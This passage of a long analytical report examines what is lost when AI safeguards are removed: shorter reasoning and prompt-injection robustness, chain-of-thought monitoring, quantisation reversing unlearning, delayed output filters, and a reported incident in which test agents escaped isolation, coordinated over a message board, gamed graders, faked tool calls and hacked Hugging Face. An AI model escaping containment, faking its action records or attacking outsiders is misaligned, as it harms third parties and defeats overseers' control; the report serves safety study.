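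Very short reasoning occasionally protected the model too. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the correct answer, the attack failed at the lowest reasoning setting, apparently because the model did not reason long enough to follow the attacker's pattern.

The results for harmful requests were less clear. An automated attacker, which reworded its request after each failure, succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. The researchers blame the test for this. Once the attacker removed any sign of bad intent, the model's rules often allowed an answer, but the grader still counted it as a success. Forty human attackers, who didn't know which level they were facing, did find the highest level harder to beat:

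| | Level 1 (shortest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (longest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Attacks found at other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The attackers collected only 20 successful prompts per level, so small differences mean little. Still, the shortest setting was the weakest by both measures.

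Zaremba and colleagues also tested attacks meant to make the model reason less, which worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. They note that a defender can watch for these attacks because the reasoning becomes unusually short. But if a company has already shortened the reasoning for every user to save money, the attacker gets the same benefit without having to shorten it, and short reasoning no longer stands out.

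### Open models and visible reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, ran similar tests on 12 openly available models. They controlled the length directly. When the reasoning reached a set number of tokens, they cut it off and made the model answer, and if the model stopped early, they added the word "Wait" so that it would continue. The table shows how often two of the models resisted an attack:

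| Attack | Model | 100 tokens of reasoning | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | QwQ-32B | about 35% | about 75% |
| Tricking the model into revealing a secret in its prompt | QwQ-32B | about 60% | about 80% |
| Plain harmful requests | Qwen3-8B | about 70% | about 70% |

Cutting reasoning off at 100 tokens can stop a model partway through a step, so these figures may overstate the loss of protection in a model that has learned to reason briefly.

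Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to a rule in their prompts to ignore any instructions in the data, which longer reasoning gave the models more opportunity to identify and apply. If so, the protection depends on the rule as well as the reasoning, and a developer who shortens the prompt to save tokens could also lose it. Similarly, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions from the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service than with no system prompt.

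*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps most when an attack resembles what the model saw in training. Models that were already robust would then gain the most from it. If this is right, shortening the reasoning would remove more protection from a well-defended model than from a weak one, and a developer couldn't estimate the loss by testing someone else's model.

All these gains assume that the attacker sees only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning itself for secrets and harmful text, longer reasoning made things worse. The share of prompt injections that one model, R1-Qwen-14B, resisted fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. They give a simple reason. If every token has at least a probability p of containing something the attacker wants, the probability of a leak somewhere in L tokens is at least

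1 − (1 − p)^L.

For p = 1/10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

This measure counts a failure even when the final answer ignores the injected instruction. Wu and colleagues say the practical danger depends on the attacker's goal. A secret in the reasoning matters if users can read the reasoning or trick the model into repeating it. An agent can also call tools while still reasoning, so an injected instruction may take effect before there is a final answer to check. A company that displays its model's reasoning might therefore make some attacks harder by shortening it.

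### Extended thinking in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic's system cards, the reports in which it publishes safety test results, include prompt-injection tests with and without "extended thinking", its name for longer reasoning. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* summarises the May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8. With extended thinking on and no other safeguards, attackers hijacked the browser agent in 31.5% of attempts. Turning the safeguards on reduced this to 0.5%. With thinking off, no attempts succeeded in any of the 129 test environments, but the safeguards seem to have been on in those tests too. If so, switching off thinking lowered the rate by only half a percentage point.

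An article on HackerNoon gives a comparison for Opus 4.6, and *Prompt Injection Robustness* (2026), an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results, gives two more. The figures are the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Model and test | With extended thinking | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, browser | 0.5% | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, a benchmark of indirect injections | 21.7% | 14.8% |
| Sonnet 4.6, operating a computer | 12.0% | 14.4% |
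| Mythos Preview, operating a computer | 0.43% | 0.39% |

Only Sonnet 4.6 was safer with extended thinking, so the 2025 result for o1 doesn't hold for every later model. But the four comparisons don't show that thinking generally makes Claude models easier to hijack, because the two smallest differences could easily be chance and all four comparisons come from second-hand accounts of the cards.

The type of task can matter far more than the reasoning setting. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attack attempts on Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model worked through a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A developer who measured the effect of shorter reasoning only on coding would find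 no loss, because no attacks succeeded there even with the longer reasoning.

Stronger models make this problem more common. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in the 129 scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8.

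To isolate the effect of shorter reasoning, a developer would have to run the same attacks on the same model and change only the amount of reasoning, keeping the system prompt and other safeguards the same. Some comparisons should be run with those other safeguards off, since they may otherwise catch everything that shorter reasoning lets through. The attacker should also be free to adapt to each setting. An attack tuned against long reasoning may not be the best one against short reasoning, which would make the cheaper setting look safer than it is.

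### What a monitor can still read

If a company switches off a model's reasoning, a monitor that reads the chain of thought may keep running, but it has nothing to check. In the notation of the first section, the reasoning is a component x, and C(monitor | X ∖ {x}) is close to empty. The company can still monitor the model's answers and actions.

Shortening a model's reasoning can make cheating easier or harder for a monitor to catch, depending on what the model leaves out. Suppose a model has to fix a program and could pass the tests by writing the expected results into the code. In a long chain of thought, it might try several honest repairs first and then write, "the tests only look at these three values". A shorter version that drops the failed repairs but keeps that sentence makes the monitor's job easier, but if the sentence is dropped too, the monitor may miss the cheating.

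Developers can train a model to be brief by rewarding correct answers and deducting points for length. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes several versions of this method. One allows more tokens for harder problems, and another compares each answer with the shortest correct one found so far. All of them target the length of the reasoning, not its content.

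Earlier experiments gave conflicting results about the effect on monitoring. According to the same paper, a 2025 study found that penalizing word count had no consistent effect, although some models learned to get around the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a simple word counter would presumably count very few. A 2026 study predicted that length penalties would make models harder to monitor and confirmed this in toy tasks, using a penalty that applied only above a fixed length.

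Each of those studies tested a single penalty. *Efficient Reasoning Training* compared three methods on three reasoning models, using a more varied set of tasks. It also measured faithfulness by testing how well an observer could predict the model's behaviour from its written reasoning. It concluded that training for brevity doesn't always do harm. It may still do harm in some cases, so a developer would have to test its own combination of model and method.

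A model that reasons less may also misbehave less often or less competently, so a fall in the number of alarms could mean either that there is less misbehavior or that the monitor is missing more of it. Such a test therefore needs to measure the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor catches, which requires another way to identify those runs. In the example of the faked tests, a person could check the finished code.

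### How rounding can undo unlearning

Quantisation stores a model's weights in fewer than the usual 16 bits each, most often eight or four. A model with 7 billion weights needs 14 gigabytes at 16 bits, which calls for a server card, but only about 3.5 at four bits, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

The simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest of a few evenly spaced values. For N bits, the distance between these values is

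Δ = (largest weight) / 2^(N − 1),

and a weight w becomes Δ × round(w/Δ). Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, use an example in which the largest weight is 200. (Real weights are much smaller, but only the proportions matter.) The step is then 25 at four bits and about 1.56 at eight.

Suppose a developer changes one weight from 30 to 34. At eight bits, 30 becomes 29.7 and 34 becomes 34.4, so most of the change survives. At four bits, both become 25 and the change disappears. A change of 4 can still have an effect at four bits if it crosses a rounding boundary, as a change from 36 to 40 would. For a weight at a random position, the probability of crossing a boundary is 4/25, or 16%.

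This matters for unlearning, which is training that tries to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, such as private data, copyrighted books or instructions for weapons. Changing the weights too much damages the rest of the model, so most methods make many tiny changes. Zhang and colleagues note that the learning rate, which controls the size of each change, is 0.00001 or less in popular tests of unlearning. Meta trained its Llama 3 8B model at a peak rate 30 times as high.

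The researchers tested six unlearning methods. Four of them include a constraint to preserve the model's other abilities. Models treated with these four retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, which rose to 83% after 4-bit quantisation. The effect was similar with two more sophisticated quantisation methods. Quantising to 8 bits made little difference.

One experiment used the Harry Potter novels. The score measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the real text, with 100 as a perfect match:

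| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Trained again without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, predictions on other text held steady | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Gradient ascent, with practice on other text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Negative preference, predictions on other text held steady | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
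| Negative preference, with practice on other text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, making the unwanted text less likely. Negative preference optimisation treats the unwanted text as an example of a bad answer.

In the first two rows, rounding slightly reduced recall of the novels in the model that had never unlearned them, and it added no knowledge of them to the model trained without them. Only the models that had gone through unlearning got better at reciting the books. Unlearning must therefore have left the knowledge in their weights and made changes too small to survive the rounding.

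Removing a safeguard usually leaves scores on ordinary tests unchanged, but here it raised them. Unlearning had also damaged what the models knew about related subjects, and rounding repaired part of that damage. For the model in the third row, the score for knowledge it was meant to keep rose from 33.7 to 51.3 at four bits. A developer who tested the compressed model for usefulness would therefore have been pleased with the results.

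Nobody seems to have expected this loss. Zhang and colleagues write that researchers had hardly explored how quantisation affects unlearning. Quantisation also removed something that another defence relied on. Developers thought of the extra bits in terms of accuracy and memory, but the unlearning also depended on them.

### Unlearning that survives compression

The obvious remedy is to make larger changes to the weights. Zhang and colleagues did this by raising the learning rate and updating only the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. For the model in the third row of the table, this lowered the score after 4-bit quantisation from 75.6 to 16.4. But the method was sensitive to its settings and could seriously damage the model. With one of the other unlearning methods, the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

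*QUAIL* (2026) builds quantisation into the unlearning itself and states the condition for failure more formally: if most weights change by less than half a step, the rounded old and new models will with high probability behave alike. This looks too broad, because a change of just under half a step would cross a rounding boundary almost half the time. The argument holds for changes far smaller than a step, which are what gentle unlearning produces.

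*KUDA* (2026) reports an unlearning method whose effects survive both 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation. The compressed models scored about as low on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge as the full ones. However, 4-bit quantisation also made the models somewhat less capable in general, so a compressed model may fail a question about weapons either because the unlearning held or because compression made it worse at answering questions. Testing it on harmless questions of similar difficulty as well would help to distinguish these explanations.

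These experiments measure what a model knows, so they don't show whether a compressed model still refuses harmful requests. By the same explanation, refusal training that moved the weights by much more than a rounding step should survive, while a light adjustment made shortly before release is more likely to be lost. A developer could check by sending the same harmful requests to the model before and after safety training, each at full precision and at four bits. If compression reduces refusals only in the safety-trained version, bringing them closer to the level of the version without that training, it has undone the training. Developers of openly released models have particular reason to run this check, because users can compress the model themselves and may never run the version the developer tested.

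### Filters that check an answer after sending it

Chat services usually show an answer as the model writes it. An output filter interferes with this because it needs a reasonable amount of text to judge. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the documentation for its Azure OpenAI service, describes two ways to handle this.

In the default mode, the service collects a chunk of the answer, runs the filter on it and releases the chunk if it passes, so the user sees text arrive in bursts. In the asynchronous mode, the service sends every token immediately and runs the filter alongside. If the filter finds a violation, the service stops the answer and tells the application which part caused it. Unlike a classifier cascade, which saves computing by thoroughly checking only some of the text, this mode can check all the text, but only after sending it.

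Microsoft promises "zero latency associated with content safety" in the asynchronous mode, but gives no figure for the delay in the default mode. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports that, with the company's own filtering software, the first token arrived after 0.55 on average when the software streamed the answer and after 3.68 when it held the answer back until it was complete. (NVIDIA gives no unit, but these are presumably seconds.) The test covered only 20 requests. Azure's default mode already releases text in chunks, so switching to asynchronous filtering should save less time than streaming did in NVIDIA's test.

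In exchange, users may see harmful text. Microsoft guarantees that the warning comes within about 1,000 characters of the violation, or roughly 170 English words. In Microsoft's own sample, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the service has already sent the text in question, up to 991 characters, by the time the filter recognises it as copyrighted.

Microsoft advises developers to have their applications remove such text from the screen when the warning arrives. This works reasonably well for an insult, which does little harm if it disappears after a second, but badly for anything a person can copy in that time. It doesn't work at all if the answer goes to another program that acts on it immediately.

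### Losing legal cover and masking as well

The asynchronous mode also reduces customers' legal protection. Microsoft promises to defend its customers against certain copyright claims over text and code that the model produces. Since 21 May 2024, this promise has excluded text that the asynchronous filter flags after delivery, according to Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. Flagged code stays covered only if the customer complies with the licence that the filter cites.

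In the default mode, the filter can block a recognised song lyric before anybody receives it, which leaves little basis for a lawsuit. In the asynchronous mode, the customer has already delivered the lyric by the time the filter recognises it, and has no cover for it. The cover still applies to copyrighted text that the filter fails to recognise, if the customer meets the other conditions.

One of those conditions is that customers whose applications write code or open-ended text must keep the jailbreak filter, which is otherwise optional, switched on and set to block. A customer who turned it off to save time, thinking jailbreaks were no great threat to the application, would also lose the defence against copyright claims. The terms state this clearly, but someone thinking about jailbreaks might not look for it in a document about copyright.

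Amazon's cloud offers a similar choice of modes, with a different side effect. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the faster, asynchronous mode doesn't support masking sensitive information. Masking replaces details such as phone numbers with placeholders, which the service can do only before it sends the text. A bank might choose the faster mode because it has decided that customers can tolerate briefly seeing rude language, then find that account details now appear in full.

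### A documented loss that is easy to miss

The providers are open about this. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, which explains the choice for OpenAI's own guardrail software, describes streaming as "Fast but Less Safe" in a heading. By default, the software waits for all the checks. Microsoft's *Content streaming* recommends the default mode for chatbots in regulated industries and the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal development tools. Microsoft's performance guide says that switching the filters off entirely "might be worth exploring" for some lower-risk uses.

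But a developer with a slow application may never read those pages. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a popular programming toolkit, lists the asynchronous filter among user-reported solutions and explains how to turn it on. The person making the change could easily miss the warning, as with the SWAPGS fences, where the explanation was in a different file from the line that a developer deleted.

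The mode has also become easier to turn on. In 2024 Microsoft offered it as a preview, only to customers it had approved for modified filtering. By April 2026 it was a standard feature for all customers, although changing the setting still required permission to edit filtering policies. The approval process had at least required someone to consider the change first.

Even the default filter can be skipped without an obvious sign. Microsoft explains in the 2024 documentation that if the filtering system is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered. The application receives the usual success code, and the only evidence is an error message in a part of the response that a developer has to know to check.

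A company could fairly easily measure how much protection the asynchronous mode loses by sending the same prompts through both modes and recording every character that reaches the application before the stop signal. The prompts should cover private data and copyrighted text as well as the usual insults and threats, because the harm from late removal differs so much between them. The test would show the typical delay, which customers can't learn from Microsoft's upper limit of about 1,000 characters.

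## The July 2026 OpenAI evaluation run without production safeguards

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had run the test without the classifiers that guard its public products, and several other layers of protection were also missing. According to OpenAI's later tests, those layers would have blocked much of the attack, made it far less likely, or revealed it earlier. OpenAI left the classifiers out to get an accurate measurement rather than to save time, so the case only partly resembles the kernel cases.

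### What happened

The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. In early July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on it. OpenAI intended them to work separately and gave them no direct access to the internet, but they could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages. They used it to leave each other messages and found a way through it to the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems and took credentials and a limited amount of private data.

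Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about the company's own systems on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in.

The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

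Impossible tasks led to much of this behavior. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks. But they believed that a grader would check how they had found each answer, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about that grader. OpenAI hadn't included such a check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

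### Which layers were missing and why

In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its deployment safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" because the test was about cyber vulnerabilities. The technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both published on 26 August, give more detail about each layer:

| Layer | In the July test | Reason given | OpenAI's later finding |
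|---|---|---|---|
| Production classifiers | off | to measure full hacking ability | would have flagged the agents' output as unsafe |
| Production harness and system prompt | a lighter setup instead | no separate reason | can cut the tendency to compromise out-of-scope infrastructure to below 1% of the baseline |
| Action reviewer | absent | no separate reason | would have flagged most dangerous actions in each tested run |
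| Chain-of-thought monitor | not running on these tests | monitoring had focused on internal coding | would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in |

Measuring hacking ability is a good reason to switch off the classifiers, because they exist to block hacking and a test with them on would mostly measure how well they work. Measuring ability is a weaker reason to leave out instructions to stay within bounds, though such instructions might make an agent too cautious to show everything it can do.

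A monitor that only alerts staff has no effect on an agent's score, so concern about scores doesn't explain why the monitor was missing. OpenAI says it was missing because the monitoring programme had concentrated on employees' use of coding agents and not on research. Cost may have influenced that choice, though OpenAI doesn't say so, since a monitor has to read the transcripts and these were often millions of tokens long.

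The comparison with the kernel cases is also imperfect because it fits GPT-5.6 Sol better than the research model. Customers get GPT-5.6 Sol with classifiers, and the tested version lacked them, much as a server started with `mitigations=off` lacks its usual defences. The research model had no public version, so OpenAI had never fitted it with production safeguards.

### OpenAI's tests after the event

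All the findings in the last column of the table come from OpenAI. The company calls its experiments with the harness and the action reviewer preliminary, and METR and Redwood had no chance to check them. The findings also concern what would have happened if the July test had gone differently.

OpenAI says its classifiers would have flagged the agents' high-risk output in ExploitGym as unsafe. METR didn't investigate this but thinks it likely the classifiers would have blocked many of the actions in the attack. When the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the agents' transcripts, the cyber classifiers interfered with the work until OpenAI switched them off.

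But the classifiers are also blunt. ExploitGym's tasks require hacking, so a classifier that flags hacking would flag the assigned work along with the break-in. It would have protected Hugging Face by halting the test, but OpenAI could have achieved that more easily by not running the test. A tester needs a safeguard that can tell an authorised attack from an unauthorised one, and OpenAI doesn't say in its statement whether the classifiers can.

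The result for the harness and system prompt is more informative because it concerns only infrastructure outside the task. OpenAI built a new test of how readily a model compromises such infrastructure during ExploitGym. With OpenAI's production setup, this tendency can drop more than a hundredfold. (OpenAI identifies the harness as that of Codex, its coding product, in one place and as ChatGPT's in others.) OpenAI tested the harness and system prompt together, so outsiders can't tell which contributed more to the drop.

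A hundredfold reduction is large, but there were a great many agents. Suppose that 1% of them would attack an outside system under the lighter setup and 0.01% under the production one. Among 20,000 agents acting independently, the expected number of attackers falls from 200 to 2. The probability that at least one attacks is still

1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 86%.

One or two agents might not have got very far. METR believes that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent would probably not have reached alone. But a single agent could start a message board and draw others in. OpenAI describes an agent that held off running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Testing agents individually could miss this influence of one agent on another.

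OpenAI ran the action reviewer, a second model that can block an agent's riskier steps, on recorded runs from the incident. This shows which steps the reviewer would have flagged, but not what the agents would have done after a refusal. The agents had days to try other routes, and the reviewer would have blocked only "most" dangerous actions, letting some through.

The agents might also have tried to deceive it. METR and Redwood found that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, where the record shows one command but the agent ran another. All the fakes they found were small experiments, and the preparations for them were visible in the transcripts. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This seems to conflict with METR's account, unless the two describe different logs. If agents can falsify the record of their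 actions, a reviewer has to catch them while they are preparing to do so.

A monitor that reads the chain of thought relies on different evidence, which the agents made little effort to hide. In their reasoning, they openly discussed how they might fool the grader, and many acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, so a monitor would plausibly have noticed. However, OpenAI's claim is about the monitoring system it was running in August, not the one it had in July. When OpenAI reviewed past runs, it also improved its monitoring for the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the August system included those improvements, the result overstates how well a monitor would have done without hindsight.

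An alarm also helps only if somebody acts on it, and people at OpenAI had already seen several signs of trouble:

- In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access that it wasn't allowed.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package service as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run.
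- On 5 July, staff discovered that somebody had taken administrator control of the package service. They rebuilt the service, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. An extra day's warning could have prevented the break-in, and the June alert had given them two weeks' warning.

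### More reasoning and more trouble

OpenAI gave the agents different amounts of reasoning, in some cases far more than its products allow. Agents given more reasoning joined the message board more often. OpenAI publishes the rates only as a chart, but it states that agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning mainly drove the incident.

Zaremba and colleagues found that longer reasoning made OpenAI's early reasoning models harder to attack, but they studied a different threat. Their models had to resist a hostile person's text, and more reasoning gave them more opportunity to recognise it. In ExploitGym, many of the agents couldn't reach their goal by honest means and could use the extra reasoning to look for other means. A developer can't assume that a reasoning setting which makes a model safer against one of these threats will help with the other.

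OpenAI presumably limits reasoning in its products to save computing. If so, the limits also provide some incidental protection, because an agent that has to stop early is less likely to probe its surroundings. OpenAI raised the limits for the test for the same reason it switched off the classifiers, and it lost that protection too.

### British tests without classifiers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident two weeks later. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The institute had deliberately switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and allowed internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

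In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code. The institute found no evidence of real harm.

No agent broke out of its isolated environment, because the agents already had internet access. AISI had considered this access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. A general security alert revealed the problem, and staff stopped the runs within an hour. According to Pinsent Masons, AISI's technical report lists the disabled safeguards as one of five possible contributing factors. CyberScoop reports that Irregular, a private company that tests models, also told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the boundaries of a test.

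GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, behaved similarly in simulations. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in independent tests Astra attempted simulated attacks on the people who maintain public software projects. It also created fake identities, and it sometimes asked for permission, received none and carried on.

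Yet in its system card for Astra, OpenAI describes the model as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Part of its evidence is a simulation based on its employees' use of Codex. Both findings could be right, because ordinary coding work rarely gives a model a reason to attack anyone. Differences in safeguards might also matter, but we can't tell how much by comparing these results.

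The British figures can't show what the classifiers would have prevented either, unless somebody repeats the exercise with the classifiers on, and AISI's report mentions no such runs. A proper comparison would need many runs, because Sol misbehaved in only one of its 35. If its true rate was 1 in 35, another 35 runs under the same conditions would pass without incident about 36% of the time by chance, so a clean result with the classifiers on would prove little. The classifiers might also end each run before the agent could misbehave, as they might have done with ExploitGym.

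### What OpenAI changed and what it cost

OpenAI still sees a need to measure what models can do without the classifiers, and it hasn't decided to turn them on for its hacking tests. It has strengthened other safeguards to compensate. High-risk code now has to run in virtual machines with two separate layers of network isolation, and OpenAI has removed the package service from that research environment. OpenAI also requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Staff receive the most serious alerts at any hour and should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

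These changes slowed OpenAI's research. In July, OpenAI wrote that stricter controls came "at the cost of research velocity". In August it reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figures. It had paused some training of its newest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI may therefore later have to decide whether to relax some of the new safeguards, a decision like the one the kernel developers faced.

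At least one later incident tested the new arrangements. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past its restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If so, OpenAI had improved its monitoring more than its response.

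### A lost protection or a failed sandbox

The July incident can be described without mentioning lost protection. OpenAI knew that the classifiers were off and why. It relied on the isolated environment to contain the agents, and that environment failed because the package service had flaws nobody knew about. Staff then missed or misjudged the warnings. On this reading, the remedy is better isolation and a faster response, and the missing classifiers are not to blame because they were not meant to contain the agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first understood the incident mainly as a security issue.

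The other reading is that switching the classifiers off seemed to give up nothing because the threat in D(s) was absent. OpenAI built them to stop customers from using its models for hacking, and an internal test has no customers. But the classifiers would also have interrupted a model that started hacking outsiders on its own, a threat in C(s) ∖ D(s). OpenAI has since concluded that the models were resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A list of the safeguards' purposes that covered only human misuse would have left out the threat from the models themselves.

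The first reading explains the classifiers better, because OpenAI couldn't have measured what it wanted to with them on, and it had put another barrier in their place. The second fits the harness, the system prompt and above all the monitor, which OpenAI could have used with little or no effect on the measurement. While the isolation held, their absence made no visible difference. Once it failed, nothing in place could stop the agents or alert anyone to what they were planning, and OpenAI's general security monitoring didn't raise the alarm that led to the discovery until 19 July. "Lost" doesn't quite fit the monitor, though, because OpenAI had not yet extended it to this kind of work.

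California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, favours a harsher explanation. He sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging inadequate testing and safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, though it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. In a statement quoted in SDP Noticias' *California demanda a OpenAI por ciberataque de agentes de IA*, Bonta calls the attack the foreseeable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had investigated thoroughly, commissioned an independent report and strengthened its safeguards. No court has tested the allegations. If Bonta could show that OpenAI left the monitor off these tests to save time or computing, that part of the case would be much more like the kernel cases. But his statement is about the company's general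 priorities, and OpenAI's published accounts don't establish whether it left the monitor off for those reasons.

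## How to find out what a safeguard protects before removing it

OpenAI did not test what its missing safeguards would have done until after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anyone planning to remove a safeguard can learn some of what it protects beforehand by testing the system without it, recording what depends on it, or removing it gradually. No method can identify everything a safeguard stops, so the decision to remove it also depends on how much the removal saves and how bad an unexpected loss would be.

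### Settings organised by threat

Most of Linux's settings for processor defences refer to a mechanism, such as page-table isolation, or to the attack that prompted it. An administrator who wants a faster server has to know what each one does. In 2025 Linux gained settings organised by threat. The Linux kernel documentation's *Attack Vector Controls* describes five "attack vectors", each a boundary that an attacker might cross:

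| Attack vector | The attacker | An administrator can consider dropping it if | Option |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to kernel | a program that reads the kernel's data | no untrusted programs run | `no_user_kernel` |
| User to user | a program that makes another program leak data | no untrusted programs run | `no_user_user` |
| Guest to host | a virtual machine that reads the host's data | no untrusted virtual machines run | `no_guest_host` |
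| Guest to guest | a virtual machine that makes another one leak data | no untrusted virtual machines run, or only one runs | `no_guest_guest` |
| Cross-thread | a program or virtual machine that attacks code on the core's other thread | scheduling keeps untrusted work away from shared cores | `no_cross_thread` |

Linux protects all five boundaries by default, but it protects the two for virtual machines only if the kernel can host virtual machines. Cross-thread protection is partial because Linux leaves hyperthreading on even where switching it off is the only way to stop an attack. With `mitigations=auto,nosmt`, the kernel also switches off hyperthreading on processors that need this.

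A company that rents out virtual machines and runs only its own software on the host can start the host with `mitigations=auto,no_user_kernel,no_user_user`. The kernel has a table of 18 processor vulnerabilities and the attack vectors each one affects, and it drops a defence only if it isn't needed against any remaining vector. The defence against MDS, a group of leaks from the processor's buffers, stays on because guests could exploit them too. When researchers discover another vulnerability, the kernel's developers add it to the table, so the company probably won't have to change its settings. These settings are much safer than `mitigations=off`, which would also have exposed the host to the company's customers.

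Kaplan (2025), in *Documentation/x86*, explains why the developers separated the user-to-kernel and user-to-user attack vectors. The kernel can control what code runs inside it, which may reduce its own risk, but it usually can't control what code runs inside other programs. However, the kernel's memory map also contains other programs' data, so the Linux kernel documentation warns that full user-to-user protection also requires user-to-kernel protection. Yet its first example setting, `mitigations=auto,no_user_kernel`, keeps user-to-user protection while turning off user-to-kernel protection.

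The table also covers only known processor vulnerabilities. Suppose the administrator of an AMD server leaves user-to-kernel protection on because customers run their own programs there. Page-table isolation still isn't turned on, since the table doesn't include the prefetch attack that finds the kernel's address.

The kernel's developers also have to match each threat with the right defences, and they can get this wrong, as they did with attacks between threads in CVE-2023-1998. If someone once added `retbleed=off` to make a server faster, that old setting overrides the administrator's later choices about which threats to defend against.

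### Testing safeguards alone and in pairs

A leave-one-out test switches off one safeguard at a time and measures what then gets through. It can badly mislead when two safeguards do the same job. Suppose a web service has two filters, A and B, and a tester sends the same 1,000 attacks through every combination:

| Filters on | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| A and B | 10 |
| B only | 20 |
| A only | 20 |
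| Neither | 900 |

Removing either filter alone lets through 10 more attacks, but removing both lets through 890 more, far more than the sum of the separate losses. Two teams could each test removing their own filter with the rest of the system running, correctly report a tiny loss of protection, and switch both filters off in the same week.

Removing the filters one at a time, with a test each time, would reveal the danger before the second removal, but the results depend on the order. If A goes first, A appears to have stopped 10 attacks and B 880. If B goes first, the figures are reversed. The filters are equally good, but the one left until last looks essential. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages over the two orders and credits each filter with stopping 445 attacks. This shares the credit fairly, but no actual removal would let through 445 more attacks.

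Pairs therefore need testing as well. With n safeguards there are n single removals, n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ combinations in total, counting the full system and the one with no safeguards:

| Safeguards | Single removals | Pairs | Groups of three | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 32 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,576 |

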